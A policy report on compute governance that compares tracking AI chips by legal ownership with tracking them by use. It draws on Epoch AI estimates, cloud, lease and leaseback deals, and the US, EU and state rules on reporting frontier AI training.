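# Tracking AI chips by use rather than ownership in compute governance

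## Who owns AI chips, and who uses them?

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the hardware that trains and runs it. Governments restrict the export of powerful processors, and several attach duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Some researchers would also keep count of the chips themselves. Such a rule needs a responsible party, and the easiest to find is the company that bought the chips or holds title to them. Often a different company runs its models on the chips, because they are rented through cloud contracts, leased, or held by special financing companies. It is therefore unclear whether duties tied to ownership reach the companies that lawmakers have in mind, and whether duties tied to use would do better.

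### What there is to count

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the massively parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Chips appeal to regulators because they are physical objects that someone has to ship, house and supply with about 1,000 watts of electricity each, whereas code and know-how can cross a border in an email. Few firms make them, too. By late 2025, five designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, about half of them Nvidia's, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading designs. Huawei is the main exception, because American export controls pushed it into a separate manufacturing chain. A government that wants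 to know how many chips exist can therefore start with the order records of a few companies.

Developers wire thousands of chips together into a cluster to work on one job. Two easily confused measures, FLOP and FLOP/s, describe what a cluster does. FLOP counts floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), so it measures an amount of work, such as a whole training run. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of those operations a machine can do each second. A hundred thousand H100s running at their rated 8-bit speed would do about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in ninety days, though real training runs fall well short of the rated speed. A legal threshold in FLOP applies to a piece of work, while one in FLOP/s applies to a machine, whose user can change from one job to the next.

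Chips differ in speed, so a plain count is a poor measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's 1,979 trillion per second, then multiplies by the number of chips. One Amazon Trainium2, with a peak of 1,299 trillion per second, equals about 0.66 H100e, and one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3. The conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI calls it approximate and considers it most reliable for training, where raw arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

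### From the maker to the user

Stargate Abilene, a data-centre campus in Texas, is a fairly simple example of how several companies can be involved between a chip and its user. Nvidia designed the chips, Oracle is reportedly buying all of the computing equipment, and Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site. OpenAI uses the chips, but Epoch AI knows of no stake that OpenAI holds in the campus.

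Nvidia is the maker of the chips, and Oracle is the owner because it holds legal title to them. Oracle is also the cloud provider, because it rents out their capacity. If the arrangement follows the usual pattern of cloud rental, Oracle is the operator too, meaning that it runs the cluster. OpenAI is the user, because the chips do its work and it decides what that work is. An inspector who looked up the owner of the buildings might find neither Oracle's name nor OpenAI's.

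In other cases, there are more companies between the chips' owner and their user. For instance, Microsoft acquires capacity from "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, and Epoch AI notes that Microsoft then rents this capacity to its own customers.

The user can also be hard to identify. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres. When Amazon's chips answer a query to Anthropic's model Claude on behalf of an Amazon customer, at least three parties could count as the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns the capacity to the developer if the developer pays for it. It therefore counts this capacity as Anthropic's, but excludes from OpenAI's total the equivalent Microsoft capacity that ran OpenAI's models in 2025, because OpenAI did not pay for it. Epoch estimates that this choice could change a developer's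 total by 10 to 25%. A regulator would have to make the same choice in a legal text.

### The owners

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies are known as hyperscalers, and all except Meta rent out capacity on a large scale. Google owns the most, with around 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

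Epoch earlier put the five's share at about two-thirds. Part of the difference comes from a double-counting error. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, once as Oracle's and once under "Other", and cut the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. That correction alone would raise the five's share from two-thirds to about 70%.

Nobody publishes a list of who bought which chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from the sellers' accounts. For Nvidia, it converts reported revenue into numbers of chips and divides these among customers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and outside analysts have estimated how much each one bought. Epoch compares the result with what the customers spent on equipment and buildings, and adjusts it where the two do not match. For example, it raised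 Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from about 11% to about 13% because Meta's investment had grown too fast to fit the lower figure. For custom chips, Epoch assigns every TPU through 2025 to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. It then runs the model many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and reports the median and the middle 90% of results. For Google's TPUs, that range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports most confidence in the underlying sales figures for Nvidia and least in those for Trainium.

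### The users

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a second set of estimates, covering the capacity that five leading developers use. The table gives the medians and 90% intervals from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For comparison, the last column shows the capacity attributed to each developer or its parent company in Epoch's ownership estimates.

| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Owned by the developer or its parent |
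|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | very little |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | about 5 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | about 2.3 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | about 550,000 |

The ownership and use columns count chips at different stages. Ownership figures mostly count chips from when the seller books the revenue, after which a chip may spend weeks or months in transit or awaiting installation. Use figures count chips that are running and available to the developer, whether or not they are busy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million were in operation, or 12 million if installation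 takes two quarters instead of one. OpenAI's share of the operating stock was therefore between 10 and 15%, and all five developers together probably used less than half.

The figure for OpenAI has the firmest basis. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides that power among the types of chips Nvidia was selling as the capacity grew, using the wattage of each type of server, and adds up the H100-equivalents (H100e). The interval is wide mainly because it is unclear to what extent OpenAI's figure includes cooling and other overheads, and how quickly new chips went into service. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar estimate of 1.64 million H100e.

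Epoch had no such disclosure for Anthropic, so it relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The memo comes from a competitor, and Epoch widens the estimate to a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch also has to guess the mix of chips. It assumes that Trainium2, which does less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest models, accounts for about half the power. At roughly 865 H100e per megawatt, the median estimate is 1.19 million H100e. The memo gives Anthropic nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, a late surge in capacity or an error in the memo could explain the difference.

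For Google and Meta, the parent company's total fleet is reasonably well understood, but how it is divided internally is not. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the other, which gives DeepMind 46% of the chips in operation, and says this involves a good deal of guesswork. The figure for SpaceXAI, the smallest entry in the table, is also slightly uncertain, since Epoch's documentation lists 635,000 H100e and the announcement lists 615,000.

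The sources of these figures matter to a regulator as much as the totals. The best figure is available because OpenAI chose to publish it, and the figure for Anthropic is available because a memo leaked.

### What "owner" means in these figures

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", and Epoch advises against using the numbers to determine a company's assets. Some of the chips it lists under a technology company may belong in part to outside investors, through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle (a company set up to hold particular assets and the debt that paid for them). For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis, jointly with investors, but Epoch counts all of it as SpaceXAI's for simplicity. Ownership of Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will also be divided.

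Cloud chips are counted under the company that owns them, even when another company uses them. Amazon's campus in Indiana, for example, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to some 470,000 H100s. These count as Amazon's, although by most reports Amazon built the campus for Anthropic, and Epoch presumes that Anthropic is its sole or main user.

Epoch looks past legal title when a financing vehicle holds it, but counts a cloud company that holds title as the owner. This is a defensible way to describe which companies control the hardware, as Epoch set out to do, but it makes the data a poor guide to how an ownership rule would work. If a technology company sold its chips to a financing vehicle and leased them back, Epoch might well still list the company as the owner, while a statute that used "owner" in its legal sense could fail to cover it. The 71% therefore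 does not measure legal title, and the share that the five companies own outright may be lower.

### Two mistakes that owner data invite

A regulator who works from a list of chip owners can overlook a very large user. At the end of 2025, a rule covering companies that owned at least 1 million H100e would have included Google and Meta but missed OpenAI, which used more than any other developer by Epoch AI's median estimate, and Anthropic, which came third. Sellers' records would have helped only a little. Nvidia wrote in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, but did not name the company. Epoch AI takes it to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

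*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that the location of a large cluster does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many are open to remote customers. Oracle, for example, counts the Chinese company ByteDance among its AI cloud customers and serves Chinese customers from data centres that are reportedly outside China. China's share of chip ownership does not include that capacity.

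Counting chips by owner can also make a company that rents out chips look like an AI developer. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, owned about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, well over its estimate for SpaceXAI. A list of owners would therefore rank CoreWeave as the more important AI company. But its business is renting out chips, and a single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, supplied 72% of its revenue that year. Questions to CoreWeave about the safety of the models on its machines would mostly concern models developed by others.

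Some companies both rent out AI chips and use them to develop their own models, and the split can change within months. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had bought xAI, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. That left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million of the roughly 1.4 million H100e in the two data centres by mid-year. Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, has also contracted to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026. Even Epoch AI's table of record-setting data centres, which lists owners and users separately, gives Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, some twenty months before Anthropic agreed to rent it.

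## How do leases and sale-and-leaseback deals separate the owner from the user?

Anthropic rents Colossus 1 under a cloud contract, the most familiar of four arrangements in which one party legally owns AI chips and another uses them. The others are a lease of whole machines, a purchase by a financing vehicle that leases the chips out, and a sale-and-leaseback, in which an owner sells its chips and immediately leases them back. The table gives the usual terms, though individual contracts can change almost any of them.

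| Arrangement | Holds title | Has the machines | Pays for upkeep | Decides what runs | At the end of the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | Cloud company, or a lessor behind it | Cloud company | Cloud company | Customer | Access stops; the cloud company finds another customer |
| Lease of whole machines | Lessor | Lessee | Depends on the lease | Lessee | Lessee returns the machines, renews or buys |
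| Vehicle that buys and leases out | Vehicle | Lessee | Usually the lessee | Lessee | Vehicle sells the machines or leases them again |
| Sale-and-leaseback | Buyer | Seller | Usually the seller | Seller | Seller returns the machines or takes title back |

### Cloud rental

A cloud customer buys a service. The provider houses the machines in its own data centre, pays for power and repairs, and promises a certain level of performance. The customer chooses the jobs and sends them over a network. The provider cuts off access if the customer stops paying. If performance drops, the customer may have the right to withhold payment, according to *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance on how companies finance AI chips. Lenders to cloud companies therefore want live reports on how well the service is running.

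Even a contract that runs for years can end early. Space War reports that Anthropic's deal with SpaceX runs to May 2029, but that either party can end it on 90 days' notice. Google's runs to June 2029 at $920 million a month, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*. If Anthropic gave notice, the chips could be training another company's model three months later, in the same building and with the same owner and operator. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* points out that Anthropic also competes directly with SpaceX's own AI assistant, Grok. Sharing a data centre would therefore be a poor reason for a regulator to treat the two companies as one developer.

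### Leases of whole machines

A lease gives the customer the use of particular machines for a fixed period. The lessor keeps title, and the lessee installs the machines in a data centre it runs or hires. The lessee normally owes rent whether or not it uses them. In a "triple-net" lease, the lessee also pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes. If the lessee defaults, the lessor can take the machines back, lease them to someone else and claim the unpaid rent from the lessee or its guarantor.

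The lessor may know little about the chips it owns. A cloud company that runs a cluster can see which customer has which machines and how much power they draw, but a lessor under a triple-net lease does not need to enter the data centre and may be an investment fund with no engineers.

The split also makes it less clear who has to comply with the law. Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing*, another law firm's analysis, warns that when title stays with the lessor, the parties may disagree about who is responsible for export-control compliance, who provides the certificates naming the end user, and what happens when the lessor leases the same chips to a second customer. The firm advises settling all of this in the lease.

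### A vehicle that buys chips to lease them out

Valor Equity Partners, an American investment firm, manages Valor Compute Infrastructure (VCI), a fund that buys AI chips and leases them out. In January 2026 the asset manager Apollo (2026) announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing to help VCI buy $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips, and lease it to a subsidiary of xAI. SpaceX bought xAI the following month.

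Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary for investors of notes issued in February 2026, gives the mechanics. The amounts are the same as in the January announcement, although the later date and the "2" in the name leave open whether this is the same purchase or a second one on the same plan. The deal works as follows:

1. Apollo and Valor set up a new company, VCI Asset Holdings 2 LLC, to hold the chips and the debt.
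2. Investors led by Valor put in $1.9 billion of equity. Lenders led by Apollo put in $3.5 billion at a fixed 7.375% a year, with first claim on the company's assets.
3. The company buys the chips directly from the manufacturer.
4. It leases them for five years on triple-net terms, so the lessee bears the running costs.
5. The rent services the debt, and SpaceX guarantees it.

The equity investors receive what is left of the rent, plus what Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, called "upside through ownership of the compute assets" in Apollo's January announcement. Nvidia is one of those investors, so it has a stake in the fund that buys its chips.

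This is a purchase and lease, not strictly a leaseback, because the vehicle buys new chips from the manufacturer and xAI has nothing to sell. The result for a regulator is much the same, because the vehicle holds title while xAI's staff install and run the machines and choose the work. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX told investors that it controls the scheduling of work in data centres whose processors it owns or leases.

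A default could change the chips' user or their owner, depending on who defaults. If xAI's subsidiary stopped paying rent, the vehicle could call on SpaceX's guarantee and take back the chips, which would probably go to a new user. If the vehicle failed to repay its lenders while still receiving rent, the lenders could enforce their claim, and title could pass to them or to a buyer. Leases often protect a lessee that keeps paying, so xAI might continue training the same model on the same machines under a new owner.

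SpaceX disclosed three such leases with Valor. The leases commit xAI's subsidiary to pay $6.99 billion, $6.63 billion and $6.59 billion, and crypto.news dates them to October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026. Gracias sits on SpaceX's board, and Valor's funds held 7.3% of one class of SpaceX's shares before the listing. The lessor and lessee are closely connected, but neither is a subsidiary of the other.

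Each purchase is hard to match to its lease, even with a prospectus, a press release and a note for investors. Private Equity Wire's *Apollo and xAI close to $3.4bn financing for AI chip capacity* describes a reported Apollo loan, also arranged by Valor, that could be part of one of the deals above or of a separate one.

Several of these arrangements can also cover the same chips. Apollo described the January deal as support for xAI's second data centre, and SpaceX now rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. If Anthropic's part includes chips from Valor, lenders have first claim on those chips, a Valor vehicle holds title, an xAI subsidiary leases them, SpaceX guarantees the rent and Anthropic decides how to use them.

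### Chips sold and leased back

The best-known candidate for a true leaseback involves Nvidia and Lambda, a cloud company in which Nvidia had invested. In September 2025 Nvidia reportedly agreed to rent 10,000 Nvidia chips from Lambda for four years for $1.3 billion, and another 8,000 for $200 million. Lambda had earlier bought the chips from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia signs $1.5 billion deal with cloud startup Lambda*, which relays a report by The Information. Other accounts, including RCR Wireless' *Nvidia strikes $1.5B deal to lease back GPUs from Lambda*, describe 18,000 servers rather than chips. The price suggests that the units are chips, because the larger contract comes to about $3.70 an hour per unit, which is ordinary for one chip but implausibly low for an eight-chip server.

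This deal does not quite fit the definition of a leaseback, though headlines called it one. In a true leaseback, the seller keeps using the asset throughout, whereas Nvidia sold the chips to Lambda as a supplier and became a user only later, when it rented them. The deal is closer to a cloud contract with an unusual customer. Nvidia is now Lambda's investor, only chip supplier and largest customer, and in August 2026 Lambda was borrowing another $917 million to buy more of Nvidia's chips, as The Next Web's *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips* reports.

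A deal that does fit appears in the notes to SpaceX's accounts, which now include those of X, formerly Twitter. In 2024, to reduce property tax, the company sold newly acquired servers and networking equipment to a local municipality and leased them back. The municipality paid by issuing the company $700 million of bonds. The rent the company owed and the bond payments it was due cancelled out, so the deal did not appear in the main financial statements.

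SpaceX did not name the municipality, but the amount and date match a deal in Fulton County, Georgia. The county's development authority approved $700 million of bonds for X to buy computing equipment for AI products, according to WSB-TV's *X, formerly Twitter, gets $10 million tax break*. Fortune (2025) obtained the final ten-year agreement, which covers equipment that X and xAI had already bought for a data centre in Atlanta. In Georgia deals of this type, title returns to the company when the tax reduction ends, according to Compute Law Blog, an anonymous site. If the match is right, and the equipment included AI chips as its purpose suggests, a register of legal owners would have listed the development authority as the owner of some of Elon Musk's AI chips.

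SpaceX also disclosed a much larger "sale-leaseback" of AI infrastructure by the same xAI subsidiary in November 2025. It recorded the deal as a "failed" sale-leaseback, which in accounting means that the equipment stays on the seller's books and the buyer's money counts as a loan, in this case about $4.5 billion. The Information linked that debt to Valor, according to Ben's Bites' *Draft IPO prospectus*.

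This seems to conflict with Apollo's account of a vehicle that buys chips straight from the manufacturer. American accounting rules may explain the difference, because they can treat a lessee as a seller if it controlled the equipment before the lessor acquired it, even if it never held title. The label therefore does not prove that xAI once owned these chips, and the Georgia deal remains the clearer example of a leaseback.

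### From single deals to a market

By the summer of 2026, chip makers were arranging this kind of finance themselves. In June, Apollo (2026) announced that it was leading a $35 billion financing for a platform set up by the chip company Broadcom. The money was to go first toward more than a gigawatt of additional capacity for Anthropic, and Broadcom hopes to support over 20 gigawatts for leading AI developers by the end of 2028. The deal resembles Valor's on a larger scale. However, Apollo did not say who would own the chips or whether Anthropic would lease them, so it is only probable that the deal involves a vehicle leasing chips to Anthropic.

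Nvidia followed in August with six partnerships with financial institutions, which together aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, according to Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised Apollo. Pinsent Masons describe the basic structure, which is close to Valor's. A finance vehicle buys chips from Nvidia, leases them to a technology company and uses the rent to repay the investors.

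Nvidia now guarantees to the financiers that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value during the lease. If chips that cost $100 million were worth only $15 million, Nvidia would have to make up $10 million. The company that leases the chips probably cannot enforce this guarantee.

If older chips stay useful, vehicles may lease the same machines to several companies in turn, with the newest chips going to developers and older ones to firms with lighter workloads. An ownership register could then stay accurate for years without showing any change of user.

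### Why companies lease

Leasing lets a company avoid paying the full purchase price upfront, and it can give a company with weak credit access to lower-cost financing. SpaceX disclosed that in June 2025 xAI issued $3 billion of secured notes at 12.5% a year. Eight months later, the Valor vehicle borrowed at 7.375%, with the chips as collateral and SpaceX as guarantor.

That comparison makes the lease look cheaper than it is, because 7.375% is the rate the vehicle pays on about two-thirds of its money. xAI's subsidiary owes between $6.6 billion and $7 billion on each lease. If each lease covers about $5.4 billion of equipment and the rent is spread evenly over five years, the cost is roughly 8 to 11% a year, and the vehicle still owns the chips afterwards. The true cost is probably higher, because payments so far have been well ahead of an even schedule. In March 2026 SpaceX replaced xAI's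 expensive notes with a bridge loan at less than two percentage points above the benchmark rate, yet it added the third Valor lease the next month. SpaceX may have wanted longer-term money, since a bridge loan lasts only about two years, but a wish to borrow cheaply does not by itself explain that lease.

Another motive is to keep debt off the balance sheet. Clifford Chance cites Meta's joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl for a two-gigawatt data centre in Louisiana. A vehicle created by Blue Owl raised more than $27 billion of debt, and Meta took a four-year lease with options to renew. This let Meta leave the project out of its consolidated accounts. SpaceX's November 2025 deal, by contrast, put $4.5 billion of debt on its books. A company's balance sheet is therefore a poor guide to whether it holds title to the chips it uses.

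Leasing can also protect a company from being left with obsolete chips. Because of this risk, lenders have usually wanted their money back within three to five years, according to Pinsent Masons. Nvidia argues that lenders are too cautious, pointing out that its six-year-old A100 chips are still in commercial use. But a lease protects the user only if the user can leave early or the total rent is less than the purchase price. On the same assumption about equipment costs, the rent on Valor's leases more than covers the purchase price, so most of the risk remains with xAI. Apollo called the January deal "downside-protected" for its own investors. A cloud customer that can leave on 90 days' notice is much better protected than xAI.

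Scarcity was the reason RCR Wireless gave for Nvidia's rental from Lambda: even Nvidia needed access to chips that it had already sold.

None of the announcements, filings or news reports on these deals suggests that a company made a deal to avoid an AI reporting duty. A company with that motive probably wouldn't disclose it, but the financial reasons are enough to explain the deals.

There is better evidence that law affects who holds title. Matt Dunn, a partner at Clifford Chance, says that moving data centres within a corporate group can cause tax and regulatory problems, so American developers want to "keep assets static while allowing ownership and financing arrangements to move around them". He was talking about data centres in general and did not mention AI rules. The Georgia leaseback is a more concrete example. Property tax depends on who owns the equipment, so the company transferred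 title but kept possession of the machines. Fortune put the tax saving at $10.1 million, or about 1.4% of the equipment's cost.

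## What do existing reporting rules count?

Unlike Georgia's property tax, the main AI reporting rules in the United States and the European Union mostly do not depend on who holds title to the equipment. One American rule, since revoked, applied to companies that acquired, built or possessed large clusters. The current rules apply to companies that train large models, regardless of who owns the chips.

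### Capacity and computation

A capacity threshold, in FLOP/s, applies to machines even when they stand idle, unlike a computation threshold, in FLOP. A simple formula connects the two measures:

computation = rated speed × share of that speed achieved × time

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set a capacity threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for clusters and a computation threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for models. A cluster rated at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take about 12 days to do 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed, or 29 days at 40% of that speed. Ten thousand H100s have a fifth of that cluster's capacity at their 8-bit rating, but running at 40% of it they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. A developer can therefore cross the computation threshold without using any cluster large enough to report. A cluster far above the capacity threshold may also never train a model that crosses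 the computation threshold, because it is used for small experiments or for answering users' queries.

### The cluster duty of 2023

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies and people that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The Commerce Department was to write a technical definition. Until it did, a cluster counted if:

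- its machines were in a single data centre;
- network links of over 100 gigabits per second connected them; and
- they had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

The order did not specify a number format for the third condition. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the threshold was about 50,000 H100s if measured in 8-bit operations and about 100,000 if measured in 16-bit ones. A company with 75,000 could have argued that it did not have to report them.

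The order also did not define its three verbs. "Acquire" most naturally covers a buyer, and "develop" covers a company that builds a cluster. "Possess" is broader than "own", because possession in ordinary legal usage means control rather than title. A person who leases a car possesses it, although the leasing company owns it.

On that reading, the duty to report clusters would still have applied when whole machines were leased. Under the Valor leases, the financing vehicle would have acquired a cluster and xAI's subsidiary would have developed and possessed it, so both might have reported the same machines. Officials would then have had to match the reports to avoid counting the chips twice.

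In a cloud rental such as Stargate Abilene, by contrast, Oracle would have reported the cluster as its likely owner and operator, and OpenAI, the user, probably would not have. One could argue that OpenAI possesses a site that it alone uses for years, but the order's passage on foreign customers of cloud companies makes this reading less likely. That passage calls the customer a "lessee or sub-lessee" and gives the duties to the provider. It does not define possession, but it suggests that the drafters saw cloud rental as a separate matter.

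OpenAI would still have had to report as a developer, because a second duty in section 4.2 applied whether a company owned or rented its chips. It covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report their training plans, safety-test results, and who owned and possessed each model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

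The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers that trained very large models. The interim test combined both thresholds, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The rules would not have covered American customers, so for a site like Abilene, the government would have received a cluster report from Oracle and a model report from OpenAI. The order did not require either company to name the other.

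### The Commerce Department's proposal

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also administers export controls, proposed detailed rules. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) kept the order's main thresholds but changed the definition of a cluster. BIS dropped the single-data-centre condition and raised the required network speed to over 300 gigabits per second. Several buildings with fast enough links between them could then have counted as one cluster, while a large cluster on a slower network would not have counted. BIS also specified that companies should rate their chips "without sparsity", meaning without a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and can double a chip's advertised speed. It still did not specify a number format.

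American companies would have had to notify BIS each quarter if they were acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" such a cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The new wording could have mattered for leases because it refers to gaining possession rather than having it. A lessee that takes delivery of new machines clearly gains possession of them, but a company that sells a cluster and leases it back already possessed it. BIS may not have intended this change, since its explanation of the rule still refers to companies that "possess" clusters.

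Two law firms' summaries of the proposal could have misled lessees about whether they had to report. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) describes it as a duty on AI developers and "computing providers", which fits a cloud company. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies That Develop, Acquire* (Barker 2024) uses "own" in its title, whereas BIS referred to possession. A company that leases machines for its own work is neither a provider nor an owner, but BIS's wording fits it well.

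The proposal had no clause on affiliates. It covered companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, but apparently not their subsidiaries incorporated abroad. It applied the reporting threshold to each cluster separately. A company with twenty unconnected clusters of 40,000 H100s each would have had nothing to report, even at the 8-bit rating, although its total of 800,000 would be close to the size of CoreWeave's fleet. The proposal left unclear whether anyone had to report a cluster divided among several related companies.

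The reports also might not have identified users. After each notification, BIS would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The listed topics were the training and security of models, ownership of their weights, safety tests, and other information about safety or national security. The list omitted the cluster's customers. It also omitted the cluster's location and computing power, though the order had specifically mentioned both. BIS could have asked about these too, but a cloud company that trained no models would have had little to report on most of the listed topics.

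BIS thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time. It had already collected some of the information through a compulsory survey, which it sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. A new order that month, reproduced in CustomsMobile's copy of the notes to the US Code, required officials to review every action taken under the revoked one. Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) had closed in October 2024, and a website that tracks federal rules still listed it as a proposed rule in February 2026. The proposal has probably been abandoned. The bureau had based it on both Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act,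 which lets the president collect information from industry, so the revocation did not by itself rule out a similar rule.

### Laws that count computation

The EU's AI Act has the lowest general threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. According to the Act's recitals, that total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A cluster at the American capacity threshold could perform 10²⁵ operations in 28 hours at full speed. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing such risks.

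The Act applies to the "provider", meaning the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company that pays a contractor to train its model on a third company's chips can therefore be the provider. The Act sets no revenue condition, and the threshold does not depend on the provider's size or affiliates.

California, New York and Illinois set a threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly adaptable model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or started to train such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The definition has no condition about who owns or possesses the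 hardware.

Frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a model, and must report serious safety incidents. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly give the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The law took effect in January 2026.

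New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version also had a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The amendments aligned the act's scope with California's law, and the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same computation and revenue thresholds as that law. It exempts New York universities doing academic research, and applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

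RAISE also requires large frontier developers to file a statement naming their owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. A lessor such as Valor could appear on the list for holding enough shares in the developer or its parent, but not for owning the chips the developer uses.

Illinois' SB 315 became law in July 2026 as *Public Act 104-0538*. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and requires a published risk framework from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls its definitions "materially identical" to those in California and New York. An earlier version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also required a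 disclosure statement from 2027 and an annual independent audit from 2028.

These state laws apply wherever the developer is based. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in effect means every major developer in the world. The firm says only a handful of models have crossed 10²⁶ operations so far, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

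### Whose revenue counts

The state laws define an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling parent with it, directly or through intermediaries. SpaceX's revenue therefore counts towards the $500 million threshold for its subsidiary xAI. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that affiliates could include major investors. But an investor would have to control the developer, and buying chips and leasing them to a developer does not normally give the investor control.

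This clause makes it hard for a large corporate group to escape the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But it adds together only the group's revenue. However many chips a parent company owns, they don't count until someone uses them to train a model, and the computation threshold applies to each model separately. New York's law, like the earlier Illinois text, defines "person" to include a joint venture or a group acting in concert, which could help if several companies train one model together. California's law has no such definition.

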